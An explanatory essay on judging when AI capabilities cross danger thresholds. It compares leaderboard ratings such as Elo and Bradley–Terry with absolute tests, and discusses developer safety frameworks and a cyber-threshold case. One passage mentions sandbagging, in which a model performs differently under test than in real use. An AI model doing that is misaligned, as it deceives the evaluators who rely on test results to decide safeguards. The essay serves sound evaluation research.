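# Relative and absolute scales for judging when AI capabilities cross danger thresholds

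## What a danger threshold asks of a measurement

A capability threshold is a described ability, such as giving novices serious help with a biological weapon, at which an AI developer or regulator requires new safeguards or a halt. Several large developers have written such thresholds into public safety frameworks since 2023. They check their models against these thresholds before release and, for the most dangerous abilities, during development too. Nobody can observe such an ability in a model directly, so developers score the model on tests and use the scores, along with other evidence, to judge whether it has reached a threshold. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, these frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

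The scores are broadly either relative or absolute. On a relative scale, such as a leaderboard ranking, a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. An absolute scale measures the model against fixed tasks, people or outcomes, so its score doesn't depend on which other models exist. One example is the share of a fixed set of simulated break-ins that the model completes.

### From a described ability to a decision

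OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, OpenAI defines a High threshold, where a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical threshold, where it opens an unprecedented new route. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High biological threshold if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could do with 2021 tools.

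That description contains no score. The scores come from automated tests that stand in for the ability. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a level of performance that suggests the model may have reached the ability. The general term is cut-off, the value on a measurement scale that people take to show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. An internal group of OpenAI leaders then weighs the scores against everything else it knows, including how much it trusts the tests. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or order slower and more expensive work such as laboratory studies and expert attacks on the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A High finding means the company must have adequate safeguards in place before deployment. A Critical finding also requires safeguards during development, which must halt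 until the company has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. Failure to rule this out was enough for OpenAI to tighten its security controls and pause internal work on Astra that did not yet comply with them.

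By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a firm finding that Astra had crossed the higher threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Working with experts, it had also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI had by then delayed parts of the model's development and release. Two days later, it released Astra with stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists these, including automatic monitoring whenever the model uses tools. So crossing even the higher threshold delayed the release and added conditions to it, but did not prevent it.

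Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was redrafting the framework after Astra neared the Critical level. OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels in November, when its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) grouped tests by whether they inform a High or a Critical finding.

Anthropic has moved further from preset numbers. In its first policy, from 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says that in 2024 it gave up tests specified in advance because they might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It asked instead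 for an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. The version that took effect in July 2026 still describes thresholds in words, and Anthropic writes there that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed them. This arrangement is more flexible, but judging whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold still requires a scale for measuring the distance.

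### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares ability with two other things a regulator could set a limit on.

A compute threshold sets a level for the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and puts stricter duties on its provider. Developers can forecast this number early, and there is little room to dispute it. But it is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that need closer study.

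A risk threshold directly limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries have used such thresholds for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI risk threshold might require that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage rise by no more than a set number of percentage points.

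Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the most principled of the three but, for now, the least usable. Estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that had to stay under a limit would have a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. That seems right, but the case for putting a capability threshold at one level rather than another still rests on a risk estimate, even if nobody has written it down.

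### Why rank is not enough

In a 1963 article on measuring what students learn, the psychologist Robert Glaser distinguished relative from absolute scores. He called scores norm-referenced if they compare a student with other students, and criterion-referenced if they compare the student with a standard of performance. A rank in the top tenth of the class is norm-referenced. A driving test is criterion-referenced because it measures whether a person can drive, so the best candidate in a weak group can still fail.

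A danger threshold is a fixed standard, like the driving test, so judging whether an AI system has crossed it takes more than a comparison with other systems. Suppose a guard wants to know whether any of three runners could jump the four-metre ditch around a storehouse, but has only their finishing order in a race. If the winner can jump 3.6 metres, the runner-up 3.4 and the last 3.2, the storehouse is safe. Suppose training then adds a metre to every jump without changing the finishing order. All three can now cross, but the race result and the differences between their jumps are the same as before. Only a comparison with the ditch reveals the change. Rankings can also change when jumping ability doesn't, since a faster newcomer can push the winner into second place without shortening anyone's jump.

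A model's rank doesn't show whether it is dangerous, because the best model in a weak year may be harmless and the tenth-best in a strong year may be dangerous. Elo ratings have the same limitation. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one competitor beats the other, but like a table of differences between runners' jumps, it doesn't show whether either can clear the ditch. A relative result helps in judging danger only when somebody knows how one of the competitors compares with the threshold itself. For example, if a runner has tried the ditch and fallen in, anyone with a shorter jump will fall in too.

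### What kind of number a score is

People often confuse this classification with another, which sorts scales by the arithmetic their scores allow. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set it out in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). On an ordinal scale, such as leaderboard ranks, only the order is meaningful, so any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius. Elo ratings form an interval scale, because adding 1,000 points to every competitor's rating changes no prediction. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Training compute is measured on a ratio scale, and so is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate.

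The scale type of a measurement does not carry over to the ability behind it. A model that solves 40 out of 100 tasks has solved twice as many as one that solves 20, but we don't know whether it is twice as skilled. It is usually safest to treat a benchmark percentage as an ordinal measure of skill.

An ordinal scale may be enough for applying a cut-off. If *x* is the model's score, *c* the cut-off and *f* any strictly increasing function, then *x* ≥ *c* exactly when *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*c*), so stretching the scale unevenly doesn't change whether the model reaches the cut-off. Mineralogists have long used an ordinal scale, the Mohs scale of hardness, which ranks a stone by which of ten reference minerals it can scratch. Its steps are very unequal, but "scratches quartz" means the same today as in the nineteenth century. That makes the Mohs scale absolute as well as ordinal, unlike Elo, which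 is an interval scale but a relative one.

Adding a safety margin to a threshold requires more of the measurement. A margin stated as a multiple makes sense only on a ratio scale, and it is informative about danger only if ability grows with the measured quantity in some known way. Anthropic once prescribed a sixfold buffer in its testing method, but dropped it in 2024 because it judged the science of evaluations too immature to determine how large the buffer between a model and a threshold should be.

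### Human baselines and the blurred line

The difference between relative and absolute scales is one of degree. Even a seemingly absolute pass mark such as "expert level" compares a model with the experts who took the test, with the training and tools they had that year. If the next group of experts has AI assistants, "expert level" becomes a higher bar.

Developers keep the baseline from shifting by writing dates into their definitions. OpenAI's biological threshold refers to 2021 tools, and it defines High ability in AI research as an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns a well-resourced team that could use a model to do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading weapons specialists, where "otherwise" means,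 for example, with only the best AI models of 2023. A dated baseline stays fixed, which is most of what one wants from an absolute scale, but it gets harder to reconstruct as the years pass.

Koessler and colleagues define frontier systems as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and they point out that this line moves as models improve. A rule can therefore have an absolute trigger but apply only to models selected by a relative standard.

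### Four requirements

Using a cut-off *c* means concluding that a model has a dangerous ability if it scores at least *c* and lacks it otherwise. This inference works only if scores keep the same meaning over time, are linked to the harm, distinguish small differences in ability near the cut-off, and have a known error.

The fixed meaning matters because developers choose *c* before they build the models they will apply it to. Even an absolute test can lose that meaning if the answers leak into a model's training data, because scores then rise with no change in ability. OpenAI worried that leaked answers might explain Astra's perfect score, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The flaws were disclosed only between June and August 2026. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

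The link to harm is probably the hardest to supply. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno argues that a skill becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm" for a particular actor. Musheno cites two findings that show how far a score can be from that point. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. Today's models are much stronger, so the trial offers no reassurance about them. But models would have crossed a threshold based on protocol-writing well before anyone had shown an effect on laboratory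 work.

A test has resolution at a threshold if models just below it and models just above it get different scores. When a model gets a perfect score, the test can't distinguish it from a more capable one. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench showed that it was at least good enough at attacking known flaws to pass every test, but the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws, which ExploitBench doesn't measure. Evidence about those had to come from the experts and their hardened browser.

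Part of the error in a score comes from chance, and this part can be calculated. If a model succeeds at each task with probability *p*, independently, its score on *n* tasks has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 20 tasks and *p* = 0.5, that is about 11 percentage points. If the cut-off is 12 tasks out of 20, a model with a true success rate of 50% will reach it in about one run in four, and a model with a true rate of 70% will miss it in about one run in nine. Using more tasks reduces this error.

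The other part of the error makes tests underestimate a model, and its size is much harder to estimate. Testers may fail to draw out a model's best work, and outsiders may later find better tools and prompts. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also says that "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently under test than in real use, calls for a conservative upper estimate.

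### Tests that can only rule out

Few tests meet all four requirements, and developers have often used a weaker kind, called a rule-out test. It tests for something that a dangerous ability requires, so failing it shows that a model lacks the dangerous ability, but passing it doesn't show that the model has it. For example, a model that cannot troubleshoot a routine laboratory procedure cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen, but troubleshooting is only one of the skills it would need.

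Under OpenAI's framework, if a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the reviewing group may conclude without further research that it lacks the High or Critical ability. If the model scores higher, the group may do more research. This worked well while models were weak. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its confidence in releasing its models had rested on their limitations. As models improve, they score too high for one test after another to rule out the ability, and the developer can neither exclude the ability nor yet establish it, as was the case for OpenAI on 7 August 2026.

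Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the model had every chance to pass. OpenAI therefore aims to test versions that almost never refuse a request on safety grounds, at the highest capability settings and with the best supporting software it has.

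## How pairwise comparisons become ratings

The best-known relative scale for AI models is the leaderboard of Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public website that has collected votes on chatbots since April 2023. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a rating of 1,527. Voters only said which of two answers they preferred, and a statistical model turned their choices into these ratings.

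### From votes to a table of wins

A visitor to the site types any request, and two models answer it side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from swaying the vote, and that the platform, not the visitor, chooses which two models appear.

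Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask visitors to compare answers because it is hard to get a large crowd to grade by one standard. Two visitors who think equally well of an answer may score it seven and nine out of ten, but each can say which of two answers they prefer.

The votes add up to a table of wins. Here is an invented one for three models, in which each pair met 100 times and nobody voted for a tie:

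| Wins by | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 64 | 70 |
| B | 36 | – | 64 |
| C | 30 | 36 | – |

In real tables, the number of comparisons varies much more from pair to pair. Chiang and colleagues show voters closely matched pairs more often, because those results are the least certain, and then weight each vote to correct for how often its pair appeared.

### The Elo formula

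Chess organisations have used the Elo system for over 60 years to turn results like these into ratings. If *D* is A's rating minus B's, the system predicts that A will beat B with probability

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>).

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points gives 76% and 400 points gives 91%.

The pattern is easier to see in odds, which are 10<sup>*D*/400</sup> to 1 in A's favour. Adding rating gaps multiplies the odds. If A leads B by 100 points, its odds are 1.78 to 1, or 64%. If B also leads C by 100 points, A's odds against C are 1.78 × 1.78 = 3.16 to 1, or 76%, even if A and C have never been compared. Real votes don't have to follow this pattern, and sometimes they favour A over B, B over C, and C over A.

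Under the original system, ratings change after every game:

new rating = old rating + *K*(*S* − *E*)

Here *S* is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie, and *K* sets the step size. Suppose *K* is 32 and A, rated 1100, plays B, rated 1000. A gains 11.5 points if it wins and drops 20.5 if it loses, while B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. If A wins 64% of the time, as the ratings predict, its gains and losses cancel out in the long run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes each update as a small step towards ratings that fit the latest result better. A large *K* lets ratings adapt quickly but makes them noisy.

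However, the final ratings depend on the order of the games. If two models start with equal ratings and win one game each, again with *K* at 32, the winner of the second game ends up about 3 points ahead, because beating a higher-rated opponent earns more points. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) describes a demonstration in which replaying Arena's own matches in reverse order changed the ratings substantially.

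### Fitting all the votes at once

Most AI leaderboards now use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It has the same win formula as Elo, but it assumes that each competitor's strength is fixed and uses all the results together. Write *p*<sub>ij</sub> for the predicted probability that model *i* beats model *j*, and *w*<sub>ij</sub> for the number of times it did. The logarithm of the probability of the whole table, called the log-likelihood, is

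log *L* = Σ *w*<sub>ij</sub> log *p*<sub>ij</sub>,

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of models. A computer then searches for the ratings that make this as large as possible. Papers often state the model with *e* in place of 10, as *p*<sub>ij</sub> = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>), and multiply the strengths θ by 400/ln 10, about 174, to get Elo points.

With only two models, the best-fitting rating gap predicts the observed win rate exactly. With three, there may be no set of ratings that predicts every win rate exactly. In the table above, the 64% results imply that A should beat C 76 times, but it did so only 70 times. The best fit puts A 83 points above B and B 83 points above C, which predicts 62 wins for A over B, 62 for B over C and 72 for A over C. None of these predictions is exact, but each model's predicted total wins equals its real total, which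 is 134 for A.

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains why Arena switched from updating Elo ratings after each vote to this joint fit. Chess players improve, so recent games should count for more, and federations need a rule they can apply game by game. An AI leaderboard has all its votes in one place, and most of its models don't change after release, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter. The average ratings hardly changed after the switch, but the margins of error became more accurate.

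A joint fit can also correct for known biases. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began counting some votes from conversations that had started with a single model. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias to keep it out of the ratings.

### The arbitrary zero

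Adding any constant *c* to every rating changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the difference between two ratings, and (*R*<sub>i</sub> + *c*) − (*R*<sub>j</sub> + *c*) = *R*<sub>i</sub> − *R*<sub>j</sub>.

The votes therefore cannot determine where zero lies, so whoever fits the ratings has to choose it. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, centre their scale on 1,500. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) instead fixes one model's rating at 1,000 as an anchor. An example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, rates Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,124, while LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed the same model at 1,451. Most of that difference comes from the choice of zero, though the two fits also used different votes and corrections.

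Only differences between ratings from the same fit are meaningful. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns against simply subtracting one arena's ratings from another's. The size of a gap also depends on how the fit handles ties. Arena usually counts a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls win rates towards 50%. When Arena leaves ties out, the gap between first and tenth place grows from 29 points to 36.

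A cut-off such as "any model rated above 1,500" wouldn't work, because the operator could add 200 points to every rating. A usable cut-off would have to name an anchor model, for example "100 points above this model in the same fit", and somebody would still have to find out what the anchor can do.

### How precise ratings are

Some of the error in a rating is due to chance. Near an even match, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the 95% margin for a model with *n* votes is roughly 680/√*n* points. That is ±10 for 4,273 votes and ±2 for 84,375. Arena listed ±10 and ±3 for models with those vote counts. The top model had the ±10 margin, so its true rank could have been anywhere from first to third.

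Many leaderboards estimate these margins by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new set of votes at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and refitting the ratings. Doing this hundreds of times shows how much the ratings vary. In July 2025, Arena replaced bootstrapping with a formula that gives nearly the same margins with far less computation. Both methods measure only the uncertainty from which votes happened to be collected. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* lists sources of variation that its own bootstrap leaves out, including new answers from the same models and a change of judge.

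That omission is serious when the judge is a language model, which is often the case because human votes are expensive. Kargi and Salinas tested eight such judges on 55 models that already had ratings from human votes. The judges mostly got the order right, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98. But they rated strong models too high and weak ones too low, with an average error of 46 points. This seems to happen because the usual fit uses only who won. Each judge marked both answers out of ten on six criteria, but the fit counted a win by 9 to 8 as much as one by 8 to 2.

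To remedy this, Kargi and Salinas turned the difference in marks into a probability, so that a narrow win might count as 0.6 of a win. They set the conversion using human votes on all the models except the one they were rating. The average error fell from 45.9 points to 17.9, and the order of the models barely changed.

They then used conformal prediction to put a margin of error around each rating. For 27 models with known human ratings, they divided the judge's error by the bootstrap estimate of chance error, and took the 26th smallest of these 27 ratios as a multiplier. For a new model, they multiplied its estimated chance error by this number and extended the interval that far on either side of its rating. If the new model is statistically like the 27, the interval will contain its human rating at least 90% of the time. The typical interval was 74 to 103 points wide for most judges, and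 133 and 143 for the worst two. Without the improved scoring, widths ranged from 132 to 261.

Even the narrowest of these is fairly wide, since 37 points either way covers win rates from 45% to 55%. Kargi and Salinas note that the guarantee can fail when new models differ from those used for calibration. A model that might cross a danger threshold is likely to be unusual, so the guarantee is weakest for the models where a safety team would most want it.

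### What pairwise ratings do well

Ratings have no ceiling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Both tests are saturated, meaning they can no longer distinguish the best models. A much better successor could gain at most two percentage points on either test, but its rating could rise by hundreds of points if people preferred its answers.

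If a model wins every vote, the best-fitting gap between its rating and its opponents' ratings is infinite, so many fits include a small penalty that keeps ratings finite. Ratings are also limited by voters' judgment, because once both answers are too good for a voter to compare, the voter will call a tie or choose based on style.

Visitors keep asking new questions, which helps separate strong models. In November 2025, Arena added a leaderboard that uses only the most expert 5.5% of prompts. Arena reported that this leaderboard separated models more sharply than its earlier selection of hard prompts, which included about a third of all prompts.

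Pairwise voting also needs no answer key, so it is useful for work that has no single right answer, such as summarising what researchers know about a question. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked questions about the scientific literature and voted on the models' answers. They picked a winner in 89% of the 20,832 votes.

When questions have an answer key, a plain score shows what share of them a model answers correctly, which a rating leaves out. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 language models on 6,690 multiple-choice questions about maintaining industrial equipment, and the best model scored only about 74%. A rating fitted to the same results would show how far that model was ahead of the others, but not that it got about a quarter of the answers wrong.

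Arena's ratings lose similar information when voters choose "both are bad," the only one of the four options that judges the answers against a standard rather than against each other. SciArena recorded 587 such votes. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only differences between models, so a fit can count such a vote as a tie or drop it. Either way, the rating doesn't show that both answers failed.

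### What a rating gap shows about danger

A 100-point lead means that people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 64% of the time, given the same mix of questions and voters. Ratings track general ability over long periods, and the bottom of Arena's list is full of models from 2023. But a lead doesn't show whether either model can complete a particular dangerous task.

Suppose a developer's new model leads its predecessor by 100 points on a leaderboard, and the developer gives each model 20 attempts at breaking into a well-defended simulated network. Both models might fail every time, in which case the gap reflects no change in the dangerous ability, and the new model may simply explain things more clearly. Or the old model might fail all 20 attempts while the new one succeeds in 18, which would be a decisive change. The leaderboard could show the same 100-point lead in both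 cases, because hardly anyone asks a public chatbot to break into a network, and voters would struggle to tell from the text whether an attack would work.

Even better-informed voters wouldn't change the rating much. If 1% of the votes concerned such tasks and the new model won all of them, its overall win rate would rise from 64% to 64.4%, adding less than 3 points to its lead. That is about the margin of error for Arena's most heavily tested models.

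Astra, which crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, is a real example. It got a perfect score on ExploitBench, compared with the 78.5% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous best model for such work. Arena added Astra to its text leaderboard on 11 September 2026. On 22 November, no OpenAI model was in the top 15, while Claude Opus 4.6, which had joined in February, was seventh. The leaderboard is meant to show which model is best at everyday chat, so this ranking is not a fault. But a regulator working down the list to find dangerous cyber abilities would have examined at least 15 other entries before reaching Astra.

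## Why ratings move when the models or the judges change

Suppose a regulator finds that the top model on a leaderboard, rated 1100, can carry out a dangerous task. To be safe, the regulator sets a slightly lower cut-off of 1080 for all models. Even if ratings tracked the dangerous ability closely, this would work only as long as a rating of 1080 kept the same meaning. A score drifts when its meaning changes but the thing measured does not. Ratings drift because they depend on the people who judge and on the pool, the set of models whose results go into the fit.

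### A new average

The simplest kind of drift comes from the scale's arbitrary zero point. Say the pool has three models, rated 900, 1000 and 1100, and the operator keeps the average at 1000. Two much stronger models join at 1300 and 1400, raising the average to 1140. To bring it back to 1000, the operator subtracts 140 from every rating, leaving the five models at 760, 860, 960, 1160 and 1260.

The old leader's rating has dropped from 1100 to 960, well below the cut-off, although the model itself has not changed. A regulator who followed the rule would lift the safeguards on a model already known to be dangerous. New models could also fall below the cut-off. One that was 100 points stronger than the old leader would be rated 1050 after the next reset.

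Under the original Elo system, an older model's rating can fall even if its capabilities stay the same and nobody resets the scale. Games only transfer points from one model to another (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024, *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*), so if every newcomer starts at 1000, the average stays at 1000 however much models improve. Strong newcomers gain points by taking them from older models, and a former leader can fall below the average, to 960 for example.

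Fixing one model's rating as an anchor solves this problem. If the operator holds the middle model at 1000, the old leader stays at 1100 no matter which models join, because the gaps between the old models don't change. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes using Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, as the anchor, with its rating held at 1114 each time the site recalculated its leaderboard.

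### When advantages don't add up

An anchor helps only if the gaps between ratings stay the same, and a newcomer can change those too. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a single strength, so the gaps must add up. Suppose voters prefer A to B 60% of the time, a gap of 70 points, and a newcomer, C, beats A 90% of the time. C's odds against A are 9 to 1 and A's odds against B are 1.5 to 1, so under the model C should beat B with odds of 13.5 to 1, or 93% of the time. But suppose C beats B only 70% of the time, perhaps because B is good at a kind of question that C handles badly.

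If all three pairs meet equally often, A and B get the same rating in the best fit, because the fit matches each model's predicted total of wins to its real total. Over one game against each opponent, A averages 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 wins and B averages 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If A were rated higher, the fit would predict more wins for A than for B, both in their games against each other and against C, so their predicted totals would differ. C is rated 241 points above both, and each of the three predicted win rates is wrong by 10 percentage points.

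B has now gained 70 points relative to A, although neither model has changed and voters still prefer A. Anchoring can't undo this, because it adds the same number to every rating and so doesn't change the gaps between them. If A is fixed at 1000, B rises from 930 to 1000, and if B is fixed at 1000 instead, A falls from 1070 to 1000.

Hamilton and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Unless advantages add up exactly, there are always at least two ways of choosing who plays whom that lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules in which only one chain of games connects any two players. Applying the same idea to A, B and C gives the last row of this table:

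| Games in the fit | A's rating minus B's |
|---|---|
| A against B only, before C arrives | +70 |
| All three pairs equally often | 0 |
| A against C and B against C only | −235 |

In the last row, A is 382 points below C and B is only 147 below, so B appears far stronger than A even though A usually beats it. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because the discrepancy isn't due to chance.

Real contests depart from the Bradley–Terry model. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites earlier work in which the model fitted matches among about 200 chess programs poorly. Some contests don't even produce a consistent ranking. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) cites examples from psychology and e-sports that break a much weaker rule: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A should beat C at least half the time.

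Most tests of this rule start from the assumption that it holds and look for violations, so finding none may only mean that there was too little data. Toyoda's test starts from the assumption that the rule fails, which is rejected only if the data show otherwise. Passing it would justify ranking the competitors, but not the ratings they are given. In the example above, C beats A, A beats B and C beats B, so the rule holds, but the gap between A and B still disappears.

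### Which models meet, and on what questions

One chatbot's advantage over another depends partly on what people ask, which changes over time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena using records of about 2 million votes on 243 models. Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The paper found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian would gain from this, but only if it was still collecting votes.

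Arena listed 47 of 243 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of them. Those models' ratings depend on the questions people asked while the models were active. To see how much this could matter, Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. Over 2,000 contests, the mix of tasks shifted from the first kind to the second. Removing one model halfway through produced a completely different final ranking from keeping all four.

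Retirement can also break the chain of shared opponents that connects old models to new ones. If the pool splits into two groups that never meet, or if one group wins every game between them, the votes don't determine a finite gap between the groups. In another simulation, with seven models and few links between them, four were ranked in the wrong position.

How often a model appears can also affect the ratings. Some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explains that the site deliberately shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, this would affect only the precision of the ratings, but when advantages don't add up, it can change the ratings themselves.

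Ratings also move when the operator changes its own rules. In 2025, Arena began letting visitors vote again after a follow-up question. LMArena reported that counting those later votes lowered the ratings of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In October 2026, Arena redefined a score for how reliably AI agents use the command line, and many models shifted as a result. Changes like these may well improve a leaderboard, but anyone who set a cut-off on the old version has to work out a new one.

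### Publishing the best of many attempts

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under false names. Singh and colleagues identified 27 such variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. A developer who tests many variants and releases the one with the highest score usually publishes a score that is too high, because the highest score is likely to be partly due to luck.

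The size of this effect is disputed. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points higher than a single submission would, though a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for only 10 variants. LMArena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

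LMArena's figure looks about right for the effect of luck alone. If 50 identical models each received 3,000 votes, the luckiest would be rated roughly 14 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, but a developer free to publish either score would still have picked the higher one.

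Larger gains require variants that really differ. LMArena sees testing such variants as a benefit because it shows developers which of their models people like best. Singh and colleagues worry that developers are learning to please Arena's voters without improving their models in general. They trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on a general knowledge test slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena points out that an AI judge, not Arena's voters, decided those wins. Still, the experiment shows that a model's win rate can more than double while its general knowledge stays about the same.

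The programmer Simon Willison wrote that Arena's first reply to the paper didn't address the main problem, which was that developers could test dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best. In September 2025, Arena began labeling scores "preliminary" for models it had tested anonymously, until those models collected enough votes after release. This should remove most of the advantage a model gets from a lucky score, but it can't remove an advantage from tailoring the model to the voters.

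### Voters who become harder to please

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu asked whether people judge the same models more harshly over time. They kept only the votes in Arena's public records that compared two frozen models, meaning dated versions that vendors publish as unchanging, or open models with one published set of weights. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, from May 2023 to August 2024. Since the models stayed the same, any trend in the verdicts had to come from the voters, their questions or the way the site ran the models and displayed their answers.

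They fitted a regression in which each pair has its own starting level:

share of "both are bad" votes = α<sub>p</sub> + β × months since May 2023

Here α<sub>p</sub> is the level for pair *p*, and β is the monthly change common to all pairs. The estimate for β is 1.71 percentage points, which is large given that "both are bad" made up only 17.1% of all votes. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

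When voters did choose a winner, however, they chose the stronger model at a steady rate throughout 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes. Its share of these decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with an uncertainty of about 2 points either way over the whole period, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, and then levelled off.

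Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked several other explanations. Harder questions don't seem to be the main cause. After they allowed for language, subject and difficulty, the rise was still 1.63 points a month, and it was 1.30 points a month on easy English questions. Changes to the website don't explain it either. The rise also wasn't just stricter people replacing lenient ones, because it was 2.30 points a month when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, though this estimate rests on only 11,642 votes. People who joined later were stricter from their first vote, which suggests that they had got used to better AI elsewhere. The records don't include the questions, so some of the rise could still come from differences in difficulty that the labels missed.

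Unlike in the earlier examples, here the absolute verdict drifted while the relative one held. Only a vote to reject both answers depends on the voter's idea of what is good enough, and that idea changes. Across the whole site, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. That share showed no progress, even though the average model at the end would have scored about 78% against the average model at the start.

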